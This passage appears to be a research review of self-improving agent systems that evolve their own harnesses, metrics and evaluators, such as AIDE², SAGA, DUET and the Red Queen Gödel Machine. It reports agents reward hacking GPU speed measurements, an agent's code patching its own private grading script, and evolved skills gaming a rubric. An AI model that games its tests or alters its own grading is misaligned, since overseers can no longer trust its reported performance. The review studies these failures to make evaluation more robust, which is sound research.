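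A language model grades Harvey LAB and at least two of the other three benchmarks, so a writing style that raises scores on one could also raise them on another. Xia and colleagues therefore also evolved a harness on engineering design tasks graded by simulations. That harness gained 4.9 points on the benchmark it was evolved on and 4.3 on another, which is better evidence that the improvements are real.

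Most of RRSI's largest gain did not transfer to another benchmark, even with all the restrictions. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the harness gained 14.1 points on Terminal-Bench, the benchmark used in the search, but only 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. RRSI's largest gain on a benchmark outside the search was 4.7 points, and it came from a different run, the legal one with Claude Opus 4.8.

RRSI does little about a flaw in the score. The critic can detect a task's name in an edit, but it may miss a general trick that exploits the evaluator. A trick that works on every benchmark would pass all the other checks. The critic and the proposer are also the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so they may share blind spots.

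### Hiding the selection score from the agent

AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, shows an agent one score and uses another to decide whether to keep the agent. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, and sees a public score after each attempt. When its budget runs out, it submits one solution. The system grades that solution on private data, and the outer loop compares agents by their private scores, averaged over all the tasks.

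Suppose one agent's solutions average 0.90 in public and 0.70 in private, while a second agent's solutions average 0.85 and 0.80. The outer loop keeps the second agent, so exploiting the public score doesn't help. Every agent also has the same budget in dollars, so none can win by spending more.

In an eight-day run, the outer loop accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had spent two years developing, scored 0.749. Because the loop had selected on the private score, Srikanth and colleagues also tested both agents on four benchmarks that the run had not used. The final agent matched or beat the human-made one on all four, including a weather forecasting task unlike anything in the search.

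They also measured reward hacking when the agent wrote fast code for graphics processors, a kind of task the loop had never used. The agent saw how fast its code ran in isolation. The researchers then inserted the code into real training programs to measure how much of the speedup remained. The starting agent's code counted as reward hacking in 55% of 38 cases and the final agent's in 32%, compared with 39% for the human-made agent.

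The drop of about nine cases is encouraging, but Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which rewrites caused it and did not run the loop with a single shared score for comparison. One plausible cause is a new line in the agent's prompts saying that a private test will decide, with an instruction to prefer solutions that generalize. Another addition, a rule meant to avoid picking lucky high scores, looked equally sensible, but when the researchers replayed it on the later benchmarks, they found it had never changed a choice.

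The separation between the agent and its private score was also incomplete. In one task, the private scoring script crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the final agent's code included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a good sign because it repaired a real bug. But it also means that an agent's code could affect its own private grading, and a later patch might change the grading without fixing a bug.

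Separate scores require more trusted data, since the public score, the private score and the final test each need their own. They also make noise harder to remove, because every grade depends on many full runs of a research agent. When Srikanth and colleagues tested whether an evolved agent could run the outer loop better than the human-made one, they could run each only three times. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, and scores varied too much between runs to tell which agent was better.

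## Systems that write their own objectives and metrics, 2025 to 2026

RRSI and AIDE² both protect an existing score from the loop that optimizes it, but often there is no score worth protecting. Nobody has a formula for a good market report or a promising drug, and a company with an agent in service usually has thousands of logged runs and hardly any trusted evaluations of them.

In other cases a score exists but stops being useful. Gao, Pal and colleagues (2026) point out in *DUET* that a weak agent fails in obvious ways, while a stronger one produces plausible work whose errors are harder to find. A checker written for the weak agent may pass nearly everything from the strong one. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) concludes that the evaluation of a self-improving system should improve automatically to keep up with it.

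A system that rewrites its own evaluation needs a way to decide whether the new version is better than the old one. Systems from 2025 and 2026 base this decision on very different things, from users' comments to ten marked examples.

### AutoLibra: metrics from comments

Most people can say what an agent did wrong more easily than they can define a metric. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) turns people's comments about an agent into metrics. A commenter reads one complete run and writes what was good or bad about it, which takes less than five minutes.

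A language model splits each comment into separate points and links every point to the behaviour it refers to. For example, one user liked an agent's holiday itinerary but complained that the agent froze in the last couple of minutes, which gives one positive point and one negative point. Another model then groups similar points from all the runs. It groups the complaint about freezing with someone else's praise for a quickly written script, because both concern how promptly the agent responds. Each group becomes a metric with a name, a definition, and examples of good and bad behaviour.

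A language model then judges every run on every metric as good, bad or not applicable. Two numbers show how well the metrics match what people wrote:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{points that match a judgement}}{\text{all points in the comments}} \qquad \text{redundancy} = \frac{\text{judgements that match no point}}{\text{all good or bad judgements}}$$

The conference version of *AutoLibra* (2026) describes a run in which an agent had to find and save a recipe with chicken and quinoa. The commenter said that the recipe lacked the ingredients and that the agent found it efficiently. The judge returned four judgements, and only one matched a comment, the complaint about the ingredients. The judge marked the efficiency metric as not applicable, which left the other comment unmatched. Coverage was therefore 1 out of 2 comments, and redundancy was 3 out of 4 judgements.

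AutoLibra generates 20 sets of 4 to 13 metrics, keeps those within one percentage point of the best coverage, and picks the least redundant. It then repeats the search around the number of metrics in that set. The best coverage ranged from 60% for simulated social conversations to 88% for web tasks, and fell by less than five points on comments the method had not used.

High redundancy isn't always a fault, since someone annoyed about missing quinoa won't mention that the search box worked. High coverage shows only that the metrics capture what people noticed, and the delivery company's customers can't notice a refund that went to a stranger.

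As the agent changes, AutoLibra keeps its old metrics and adds new ones, much as programmers keep old tests when they add features. Zhu and colleagues tried this on Baba-Is-AI, a puzzle game in which the player can change the rules. In each round, two of the researchers collected comments on 18 runs and revised the agent's prompt to improve the metrics, ignoring the success rate. Early metrics measured whether the agent recognized how to win, and a later one measured whether it did subtasks in the right order. After three rounds, the success rate on 40 tasks had risen from 33.3% to 52.7%, though the comments covered only six of those tasks. The baseline was the original prompt, so some of the gain may come from having two experts revise it.

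A second experiment left out the experts' editing. Zhu and colleagues used the metrics to choose the best 10% of an agent's web-browsing runs and trained the model on them. The agent's success rate on separate web tasks rose from 34.8% to 39.7% over three rounds. It did not improve significantly when they chose runs by a general verdict on whether the agent had reached its goal.

### Retrospective Harness Optimization: the agent's own preference

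In *Evolving Agents in the Dark*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to do without human comments as well. Their method, Retrospective Harness Optimization (RHO), starts from a log of past runs with no record of which ones succeeded.

1. A language model rates how hard each past task was and describes what could go wrong. RHO picks ten tasks that are hard and differ from one another.
2. The agent attempts each task three more times. It then looks for mistakes within each attempt and for contradictions between attempts.
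3. From these notes, the agent writes three edited versions of the harness.
4. Each new harness tries the ten tasks. The agent compares every new run with a run of the old harness and rates the difference from −10 to 10.

RHO keeps the harness with the highest average rating if that average is above zero, and otherwise changes nothing. The judge tended to favour whichever run it read second, so Pan and colleagues always put the new run first.

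They tested one round of this with GPT-5.5 in Codex on SWE-Bench Pro (long programming tasks), Terminal-Bench 2, and GAIA-2 (simulated office work). The table shows the share of held-out tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Starting harness | Average of the three candidates | Candidate the agent preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 59% | 79% | 78% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 71% | 74% | 76% |
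| GAIA-2 | 29% | 34% | 37% |

The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is large, but almost none of it comes from the agent's preference. Picking one of the three candidates at random would have scored about as well there and only two or three points lower on the other benchmarks. Pan and colleagues note that the agent never chose the worst candidate, but a random choice would also avoid the worst one on all three benchmarks about 30% of the time.

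The diagnosis matters much more. When the agent received the raw logs without the notes, the new harness solved only 60% of SWE-Bench Pro. Without the notes on contradictions between attempts, it solved 56%, slightly less than the starting harness. Some of the useful notes were about the test environment, such as that the Go tools were in an unusual folder and that leftover Python cache files often stopped a patch from applying. These notes help a company whose next tasks run on the same machines, but they don't make an agent better at programming in general.

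Working without labels lowered RHO's score surprisingly little. Meta-Harness, which selects edits by their true scores on validation tasks, reached 62% after one round and 80% after ten. One round took fewer than half as many agent calls as RHO, and ten rounds took about three times as many.

In RHO, one model solves the tasks, diagnoses the failures, writes the edits and compares the results. This breaks Google's rule that whatever proposes a fix must not grade it. A single round with three candidates gives the model little opportunity to exploit the judge, so the good results don't show that the rule is unnecessary. Pan and colleagues warn that the method can amplify an evaluator's mistaken preferences, and they recommend human approval for sensitive edits.

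### SAGA: an outer loop over objectives

The preferences that RHO relies on stay inside a language model. SAGA, which Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, introduced that December, writes its objectives out as programs that people can read. It designs things such as molecules and materials, rather than harnesses. The user describes the goal in ordinary language and may add background, some initial objectives and some initial candidates. Four modules then take turns:

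- The planner compares the goal with the latest results and lists objectives, each with a direction (more or less) and, if needed, a weight.
- The implementer finds or writes a scoring program for each objective. It can research methods on the web, and it tests new code in an isolated container. If it can't compute an objective reliably, the planner has to revise the list.
- The optimizer searches for candidates that score well. By default, a language model proposes variations on the best candidates so far, and the highest scorers survive.
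- The analyser studies the scores and the candidates, writes a report for the planner, and can end the run.

The optimizer's search is the inner loop, and the objectives stay fixed while it runs. The outer loop changes them between searches. In the antibiotic project, round $k$ looks for molecules $x$ that maximize

$$\prod_i s_i^{(k)}(x)$$

where each $s_i^{(k)}$ is one of that round's scores, between 0 and 1. Because the scores are multiplied, a molecule that does very badly on one objective can't make up for it on the others. The outer loop then chooses the scores for round $k+1$.

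SAGA has three modes, which differ in how much people intervene. In co-pilot mode, scientists approve or revise both the planner's objectives and the analyser's report. In semi-pilot mode, they respond only to the report. In autopilot mode, nobody intervenes and only the written goal stays fixed. Eureka also rewrote its reward code from round to round, but it used a fixed score to choose the best version.

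### How the antibiotic objectives changed

The antibiotic runs began with five objectives: high predicted activity against bacteria, low predicted toxicity, novelty, similarity to compounds that a supplier can make, and absence of chemical motifs found in known antibiotics. Du and colleagues first let the optimizer work on these five alone. It found molecules with high predicted activity that were poor drug candidates. The search had over-optimized the activity score, which comes from neural networks trained on laboratory screens.

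In an autopilot run, the analyser found the same pattern. More active molecules tended to be less drug-like, with a correlation of −0.37. It also reported that 80% of the high-activity molecules contained primary amines and 40% contained morpholine rings, both of which the body breaks down quickly. The planner responded with two new scores. One estimates metabolic stability by counting fragile groups:

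$$s = \max(0,\; 1 - 0.15\,a - 0.12\,m - 0.18\,p - 0.10\,c)$$

Here $a$ is the number of primary amines, $m$ the number of morpholine rings, $p$ the number of unprotected phenols, and $c$ the number of certain carbonyl groups. A molecule with one amine and one morpholine ring scores 0.73.

The other score starts from QED, a standard measure of how closely a molecule resembles existing drugs, and lowers it for molecules that are large, floppy or too flat. Each rotatable bond beyond six multiplies the score by 0.9, and every 10 units of molecular weight above 400 multiplies it by 0.98. A molecule with a QED of 0.6, eight rotatable bonds and a weight of 450 scores about 0.44 before any penalty for flatness.

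With SAGA's objectives, the best molecules were predicted to be both active and drug-like, and more of them passed a set of 11 checks whose thresholds chemists had chosen. REINVENT4, an older program for generating molecules, also did better with SAGA's final objectives than with the initial ones. This suggests that the objectives themselves were useful, not just SAGA's search method.

It is less clear how much credit the changing objectives deserve. The brief had already asked for drug-like molecules, and QED was one of the 11 checks, but the fixed-objective version had no score for drug-likeness. The comparison therefore shows that SAGA can turn a written request into a working score, which is useful but easier than noticing a requirement that people forgot to state. Metabolic stability is closer to an unstated requirement, since the brief mentioned only problematic substructures in general.

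According to the supplement, objectives added after the first iteration, including both of the new scores, did not obviously improve the share of molecules that passed. All three modes had added QED in the first iteration and their final results were similar, so most of the benefit probably came from that early and fairly predictable step.

Chemical engineering provides a simpler example of a missing objective. A program had to design a plant that separates butanol from water, and it was scored only on the purity of the products. Its designs achieved high purity but included equipment that had no effect on the separation, because the score didn't penalize expense. After SAGA added objectives for cost and for the flow of material through the plant, the designs became cheaper and purity stayed high.

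### What the laboratory tests show

Du and colleagues had 28 compounds made and tested them on the bacterium *E. coli*. Four cut its growth by more than 80% when combined with a helper compound that makes the bacterium's outer membrane easier to penetrate. Only one of the four showed little toxicity to two kinds of human cell at the dose that stopped the bacteria, and that dose was high, at 128 micrograms per millilitre. Du and colleagues present this compound, which is chemically unlike any known antibiotic, as a starting point for further work.

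These compounds were molecules similar to SAGA's designs that two suppliers could make. The researchers scored them again and had an expert choose among the ones that passed. One of the two batches came entirely from co-pilot runs, in which scientists had helped set the objectives. Du and colleagues report no laboratory tests of molecules from the fixed-objective version. The tests show that scientists working with SAGA can find a new lead, but not whether changing the objectives helped.

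The other laboratory project provides more direct evidence. SAGA designed nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, to attach to PD-L1, a protein that tumours use to evade the immune system. Du and colleagues tested 24 of them, and three attached with moderate strength (dissociation constants of 300 to 400 nanomolar, where lower means tighter). They then checked whether the computer scores could have predicted which three would attach. SAGA's combined score separated binders from non-binders significantly (p = 0.03), but none of the usual scores did.

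This tests the evolved objective against real outcomes, which the antibiotic experiment did not do. But the result is fragile because there were only three binders. By a rough calculation, it would no longer be significant if one binder had ranked about three places lower, so it needs to be repeated on a new batch.

In a separate check on random molecules, five of the implementer's programs gave nearly the same scores as programs written by people. This shows that the code computes what the planner specified, but neither this check nor anything in an autopilot run tests whether the planner specified the right thing.

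### Double Ratchet: a metric built on ten examples

*Who Grades the Grader?* (July 2026) puts such a test inside the loop. Zhang and colleagues call their system Double Ratchet because it has two loops. One improves the agent's skills, which are written procedures that the agent creates, revises and retires. The other improves the metric used to judge those skills.

The metric combines small detectors, each of which detects one kind of fault. An evolutionary search adds, changes and removes detectors. It favours combinations that agree with the ten-example anchor, and it also uses consensus across a larger number of unlabelled outputs. An audit then compares the metric with a second anchor that the search never uses. People can inspect the metric detector by detector, which is impossible with a language model that only returns a grade.

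In this example run, which uses made-up figures, the delivery company wants to know whether its support agent solved a customer's problem. Experienced staff mark ten old conversations as solved or unsolved for the anchor and ten more for the audit. A metric classifies a conversation as unsolved if any of its detectors finds a fault.

| Metric | Faults it looks for | Agrees with anchor | Agrees with audit |
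| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Agent promised a refund but the database shows no payment | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 2 | Also: customer asked the same question twice | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 3 | Also: customer reported a wrong address and it stayed in the account | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 4 | Also: conversation has more than 14 messages | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Metric 4 fits the anchor perfectly because the one remaining unsolved conversation happened to be long. But long conversations often end well, and the audit exposes the mistake. The loop can also penalize metric 4 if it marks hundreds of unlabelled conversations as unsolved while the other candidate metrics mark them as solved.

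The company then uses metric 3 to choose between versions of the agent's skills. The new versions produce new conversations, perhaps with new faults, and the metric loop starts again.

Ten examples are very few for a long search. A metric that gave random answers would match at least nine of ten yes-or-no marks about 1% of the time, so a search through 100 such metrics would have about a 66% chance of finding one that did. Detectors written by a language model are better than random, but some will still fit by luck. A lucky metric would have only a 1% chance of doing as well on the ten audit examples, unless the company keeps choosing metrics by their audit results.

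### How well the evolved metric worked

Zhang and colleagues tested Double Ratchet on writing code, business database queries, and reports that have no reference answer. As a baseline, they ran the same skill loop with the true score, or with the best available rubric where no true score existed, and measured how much the agent improved on held-out tasks. With the evolved metric, the agent achieved 88% to 110% of that improvement. For example, if the true score raised an agent's success rate from 50% to 60%, 88% of that gain would bring it to 58.8%.

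A figure above 100% could be due to chance, and for reports the comparison was itself an imperfect rubric, so it doesn't mean that the evolved metric is better than the truth. The result is still impressive for a metric anchored to ten examples. But the percentage is relative to the improvement the skill loop can make with a good score, so if that improvement is small, recovering all of it is still a small gain.

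In the ablations, the metric collapsed without its anchor guards but not without the routine for managing and retiring detectors. The collapse probably occurred because a detector that never reports a fault is perfectly consistent on unlabelled data, so consensus alone can't rule it out. The ten human-marked examples therefore seem to matter more than the evolutionary procedure around them.

Even with the anchor, the evolved skills gamed the rubric in the report-writing task. The loop needed an outside judge to detect this. Because the metric consists of separate parts, the researchers could easily repair the rubric with a single detector. Afterwards, a judge that took the task into account preferred the evolved reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference.

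### DUET: a solver and a grader that take turns

In DUET, by Gao and colleagues, the evaluator is an agent with tools. A solver does the tasks, and a grader inspects its work and returns a score and a critique. Both begin with an empty prompt in most experiments. An update agent rewrites the grader's prompt in odd-numbered rounds and the solver's in even-numbered ones, so that a change in the results is easier to trace to one of them. The update agent also revisits tasks more often if their grades have recently changed, on the assumption that those tasks are still informative.

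DUET's updates use no reference answers. The update agent reads the files and records the solver produced, checks the grader's claims against them, and searches the web for good evaluation practice. DUET uses a separate set of labelled tasks only to choose which versions to keep and when to stop. It performed about as well with a fixed number of rounds and no labelled tasks, so it depends on labels much less than Double Ratchet does.

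The table gives averages over three runs. "Best rival" is the better of two established methods that use the starting grader, unchanged, to improve the solver's prompt. "Reference evaluator" means that DUET improved only the solver and used the benchmark's own evaluator throughout. The last column shows how often the grader agreed with the benchmark about which of two pieces of work was better.

| Benchmark | Starting solver | Best rival | DUET | DUET with reference evaluator | Grader agreement, before → after |
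| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial questions | 92.8 | 94.4 | 96.5 | 96.0 | 67.9% → 75.0% |
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 80.3 | 84.7 | 89.4 | 86.1 | 88.7% → 89.3% |
| Professional spreadsheets (GDPval) | 47.6 | 50.7 | 52.2 | 54.9 | 68.4% → 78.5% |
| Spreadsheet edits | 72.6 | 82.8 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 71.9% → 72.8% |

The solver improved about as much with a grader that DUET developed itself as with the benchmark's own evaluator. This is useful for anyone who has no reference answers. Gao and colleagues also emphasize that DUET beat the two rival methods even when those used the reference evaluator on the financial and customer-service tasks. But DUET edits prompts differently from its rivals, so that comparison can't show how much the changing grader contributed.

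Their ablations on the financial questions are more informative, and they weaken the case for co-evolution. When DUET took the tasks in a fixed order, the grader's agreement fell to 62.7%, yet the solver still reached 95.9. When DUET updated both agents in every round, the grader reached 70.1% and the solver 95.4. Most of the solver's gain from 92.8 to 96.5 therefore doesn't seem to require a better grader. However, Gao and colleagues tested the grader on deliberately difficult pairs, and its critiques may have become more useful in ways this test misses.

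Evidence in the other direction is also mixed. The grader improved only from 67.9% to 68.8% when the solver was frozen, but reached 75.0% when the solver was changing too. A changing solver may expose new kinds of mistakes for the grader to learn from.

A loop that kept whichever grader gave the solver the highest scores would end up with lenient graders. DUET instructs its update agent to improve the grader's checking and calibration, not to raise the solver's scores. *DecoEvo* evolves a solver's skills together with those of a rubric generator but decouples their scores, which should also remove the incentive for lenient grading. A commenter on its Hugging Face page wondered how much it depends on the first rubric, since a bad one could lead to bad results even as the two evolve together.

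Gao and colleagues tested something close to this by starting both of DUET's agents with deliberately harmful prompts. The first updates removed the harmful instructions, and the solver's score rose from 91.1 to 95.8. The grader barely improved, from 68.0% to 68.8%, even though the solver was changing throughout.

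## The Red Queen Gödel Machine: agents and evaluators that improve together

The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets a meta agent rewrite all the code of both the agent and its evaluator, whereas DUET and Double Ratchet rewrite prompts, skills and small detectors. Each run includes about 12,000 tests. The system combines the fully editable program of a hyperagent with the search method of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores each agent by how well its descendants perform.

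According to the University of Cambridge, the name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running just to stay where she is. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed the Red Queen hypothesis, that species must keep adapting to survive because the species around them adapt too.

### Why a search stalls

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues report that their searches stalled when the evaluator stayed the same for a long time. In one control run, a language model wrote scientific papers and a fixed AI reviewer accepted or rejected them. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers used for selection, so its decisions no longer distinguished better writers from worse ones. A stricter reviewer would make the differences visible again.

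A plateau can also come from noise in test results, as Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Resolution Hypothesis*. They tested pools of 100 candidate skills for a coding agent on Terminal-Bench, many times each. Some skills helped, but the usual selection rules picked the better of two skills only about half the time. If noise causes the plateau, each candidate needs more tests, and a stricter evaluator won't help. In the run with 75 acceptances out of 75, the test had clearly become too easy. The cause is harder to identify in the coding runs, because even the best agents there still failed many tasks.

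### One workspace for all roles

Each entry in the archive is a workspace, a folder of code that holds several roles and a meta agent. In the paper-writing experiment the roles are a writer and a reviewer, and in mathematics they are a prover and a grader. The roles can share code, and the meta agent may edit the whole workspace, including itself, but not the software that runs the tests and keeps the scores. The starting workspaces were almost empty. For instance, the reviewer was a single language model call with an instruction to read the paper carefully and accept or reject it.

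A frozen copy of one reviewer grades the papers of every writer in the archive, rather than each workspace's reviewer grading its own writer. The other reviewers are tested on the anchor, a set of papers with known conference decisions. The anchor papers come from the dataset that *APRES* (2026), a system for revising research papers, collected from the public reviewing site OpenReview.

The system rates a workspace $a$ by averaging first over the tasks of each role and then over its $K$ roles:

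$$U(a) = \frac{\bar p_1(a) + \dots + \bar p_K(a)}{K}$$

Here $\bar p_r(a)$ is the workspace's average success rate on the tasks of role $r$, as judged by the current evaluators. If a workspace's reviewer agrees with 80% of the conference decisions and the frozen reviewer accepts 40% of its writer's papers, the workspace scores 0.60.

### Epochs, challengers and erasure

The search runs in epochs, periods during which the evaluator stays the same.

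1. The system freezes one evaluator for each role that needs one.
2. It searches as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does, except that each test of a workspace goes to the role that has had the fewest so far.
3. Meanwhile, evaluators elsewhere in the archive build up a record on the anchor. These are the challengers.
4. At a checkpoint, the system compares the frozen evaluator with the challengers, using the anchor. The one with the best score takes over, and a tie keeps the old one.
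5. If the evaluator has changed, the system erases every score that depended on the old one and recalculates the family scores that guide the search.

The system labels every score with the evaluators that affected it and uses these labels to identify which scores to erase. In the example, the workspace would lose its writer's score of 40% but keep its reviewer's 80%, because the conference decisions haven't changed. Workspaces stay in the archive and receive new scores when the search returns to them.

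Iacob and colleagues tested the effect of erasure by running the search with and without it. They compared the ranking of the workspaces before and after each change of evaluator, using a correlation that equals 1 if the order stays the same. Without erasure, the correlation never fell below 0.90, so the new evaluator hardly influenced the search. With erasure, it settled well below 1 and did not recover, although the best family of workspaces survived.

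Some of this reshuffling could be noise, since an agent's rank is less certain when it has fewer scores. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends rescoring saved versions with different evaluators under identical conditions, which would separate the two effects. It is also unclear whether erasure led to better reviewers, because accuracy on the anchor was 95.0% with erasure and 92.9% without it, and each figure has a margin of error of more than ten points.

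### A cautious score for evaluators

Challengers may have taken very different numbers of anchor tests, so comparing their raw accuracy would favour lucky ones with short records. The system instead uses a low estimate of each evaluator's accuracy. It begins by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $S$ correct and $F$ incorrect verdicts, its belief about the true accuracy follows the distribution $\text{Beta}(1+S,\, 1+F)$. The score is the 5th percentile of that distribution, which the true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability:

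$$BB_{0.05} = I^{-1}_{0.05}(1+S,\; 1+F)$$

where $I^{-1}$ is the inverse of the Beta distribution's cumulative function.

| Anchor record | Raw accuracy | Cautious score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 of 52 | 77% | 0.66 |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.53 |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.61 |

An evaluator needs at least five results to be considered. The evaluator with 40 of 52 correct wins despite having the lowest raw accuracy, because its accuracy is much less uncertain.

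A challenger can take over without strong evidence of improvement, although Iacob and colleagues write in their plain-language account that it does so only when they are fairly sure that it is better. The rule compares low estimates of the challenger's and the incumbent's performance, so a record of 41 out of 52 would beat 40 out of 52. A challenger can also win just because it has taken more tests. This seems to have happened in one of the coding runs, where the first new reviewer had the same design as the original and scored higher because of additional evidence.

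### Keeping the cost down

Each replacement forces old workspaces to take new tests, so the system must limit how often it happens. It allows replacements only after 1, 2, 4, 8 tests and so on. In the worst case, every earlier score depended on the old evaluator, and a replacement after $c$ tests erases $c$ scores. If the budget is $B$ tests and the last checkpoint comes at $2^Q \le B$, the total is

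$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^Q = 2^{Q+1} - 1 < 2B$$

The main runs use 12,288 tests, so the last checkpoint comes at test 8,192 and the system can erase at most 16,383 scores in total. With a checkpoint every 64 tests, it could erase about 1.2 million, because the total grows with the square of the number of tests when checkpoints are evenly spaced.

Doubling the gaps also gives later evaluators, which should be better, more time to shape the search. But a bad evaluator also stays longer. One that takes over after 4,096 tests stays for at least the next 4,096.

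In the three runs with GPT-5.5, the tests used for selection consumed 65% to 69% of the tokens. To reduce the cost, Iacob and colleagues tried a hybrid for paper reviewing, in which GPT-5.5 only wrote the edits and the cheaper open model Nemotron 3 Ultra did the reviewing during the search. The hybrid reached nearly the same accuracy at about a thirteenth of the cost.

Lower token prices explain only part of the saving. By the paper's conversion, replacing the model makes a token about 3.6 times cheaper on average. The rest comes from the hybrid run using fewer tokens before it found its best reviewer, which may be luck. Nic Lane, one of the researchers, told the University of Cambridge that it was "a narrow result".

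### How much accuracy a replacement can lose

Iacob and colleagues prove a bound on the damage that a mistaken replacement can do. Let $Q(e)$ be the true accuracy of evaluator $e$ on the whole anchor and $b(e)$ the system's estimate of it. Suppose no estimate is wrong by more than $\eta$. The new evaluator $e'$ wins because its estimate is at least as high as that of the old one, $e$, so

$$Q(e') \;\ge\; b(e') - \eta \;\ge\; b(e) - \eta \;\ge\; Q(e) - 2\eta$$

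At worst, the system overestimated the new evaluator's accuracy by $\eta$ and underestimated the old one's by $\eta$. If $\eta$ is 3 points, one replacement can therefore lose at most 6 points.

If the estimates change between checkpoints, the losses from $k$ replacements can add up to $2k\eta$ in the worst case, or 30 points after five. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a similar result for loops that test programs under a time limit, where every accepted update can raise the measured score while the true score falls. It recommends occasionally retesting with a larger budget.

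The Red Queen Gödel Machine is partly protected against this because a displaced evaluator can return. As long as the original evaluator remains a candidate, the same inequality applies directly between each new winner and the original, so the total loss stays within $2\eta$. In one coding run, 11 replacements involved only eight different reviewers, so some did return.

A more serious weakness is that $\eta$ can be large. The evaluator with 40 correct verdicts out of 52 has a cautious score 11 points below its raw accuracy. If the raw accuracy is right, $\eta$ must be at least 11 points and the bound allows a loss of 22 points, so the formal guarantee is very weak with anchors of this size. Real losses are probably much smaller, since the cautious score underestimates all well-tested evaluators by similar amounts.

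### Coding with a second opinion

Iacob and colleagues added an AI code reviewer to the coding agent, although programs already have tests and the agent doesn't strictly need a learned evaluator. The reviewer judges a finished patch in one model call, while writing a patch takes many steps. As in the experiments on papers and proofs, the baseline is a hyperagent with the Huxley-Gödel search and a fixed evaluator.

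These experiments used the Polyglot exercises and, in the October 2026 revision of the paper, DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks. The table shows the share of held-out tasks solved. "Effort" is how much the base model reasons before answering. The plain harness is the simple starting point for both DeepSWE searches.

| Test | Plain harness | Fixed evaluator | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
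| Polyglot, 166 tasks | – | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| DeepSWE, 28 tasks, low effort | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSWE, medium effort | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| DeepSWE, high effort | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The lead on Polyglot is three tasks. On DeepSWE, the scores of 82.1% and 75.0% correspond to 23 and 21 of 28 tasks, a gap of two. At high effort, the gap is one task.

Each method ran only once per benchmark, so these leads could easily be due to chance. Zeng and colleagues calculated that confirming a lead of 3.4 points, the median in published comparisons of such systems, takes between 5 and 23 runs per method, depending on the benchmark. By the same formula, confirming a lead of 1.8 points, as on Polyglot, takes roughly 18 to 82 runs.

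On Polyglot, the Red Queen Gödel Machine needed 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens to beat the baseline, but on DeepSWE it used 37% more tokens than the baseline before it found its best coder.

The DeepSWE records also raise doubts about what the reviewer contributed. Every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests, so they gave the search almost no signal, as Iacob and colleagues acknowledge. The best coder appeared after only 3 of the 11 reviewer replacements. Only the final reviewer, which took over later, could separate good patches from bad ones to any degree. It accepted 21% of failing patches and only 35% of passing ones.

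The reviewer's verdicts are therefore very unlikely to have led the search to the winning coder. If co-evolution did help, it may be because the coder and reviewer shared a workspace. One early edit in the winning lineage made the reviewer support every rejection with a concrete failing case and gave the coder a checklist of the task's requirements. Of the accepted edits that changed code, 83% affected shared code or both roles. Running the search with the reviewer in the workspace but without counting its verdicts would test this explanation.

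### Robot rewards with a moving obstacle course

The experiment on robot rewards changed the tasks during the search. As in the *Hyperagents* experiments, the agent practised on rewards for a walking four-legged robot. In the control version, the task stayed the same for all 125 tests. In the other version, two slabs forming a corner appeared in some of the robot's runs after 20 tests, and wider ones after 50. A fixed formula scored the robot throughout, with no learned evaluator, but it gave more weight to a steady heading when there were obstacles.

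After five searches per version, each final agent wrote six rewards for the jumping task, which it had never seen. Iacob and colleagues report that the agents from the changing course did better. This supports the idea of making tasks harder during a run, as POET did. But people wrote the schedule of obstacles in advance, so the experiment didn't test evaluators that evolve.

### Papers that no human read

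The largest gains came in paper writing, where no test suite exists. Each writer received the title and abstract of a real paper and wrote the rest. Four AI reviewers then judged 100 papers from each writer. The table gives the percentage each reviewer accepted. "Best writer" is the best from the whole run, and "early writer" is the one found at about the same cost as the baseline writer.

| Reviewer | Fixed evaluator | Early writer | Best writer |
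| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sakana AI's reviewer prompt | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Reviewer from the *Hyperagents* experiments | 12 | 43 | 40 |
| The baseline's own reviewer | 64 | 81 | 86 |
| The Red Queen Gödel Machine's own reviewer | 10 | 29 | 31 |
| Average | 21.8 | 38.8 | 40.5 |

The average acceptance rate was 1.78 times the baseline's for the early writer and 1.86 times for the best one. One of the reviewers came from the system under test. Without that reviewer, the averages are 25.7% for the baseline, 42.0% for the early writer and 43.7% for the best one, and the ratios fall to about 1.64 and 1.70. Even the baseline's own reviewer preferred the new writers' papers, so most of the gain doesn't depend on having a reviewer from the same system as the writers.

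However, all four reviewers ran on GPT-5.5, the same base model as the writers, so a weakness of that model could raise the acceptance rate across the panel. No human reviewer saw any of the papers.

It is also unclear whether a higher acceptance rate is desirable here, because a good reviewer might reject a well-written paper about experiments that nobody ran. The starting writer was a single call to a language model, with no step for running experiments, and the edits that led to the best writer concerned prompts, length and formatting. One edit let the writer continue from where its output had stopped, and another recovered papers that had been wrapped in the wrong format. These repairs are useful, but they add no evidence for a paper's claims.

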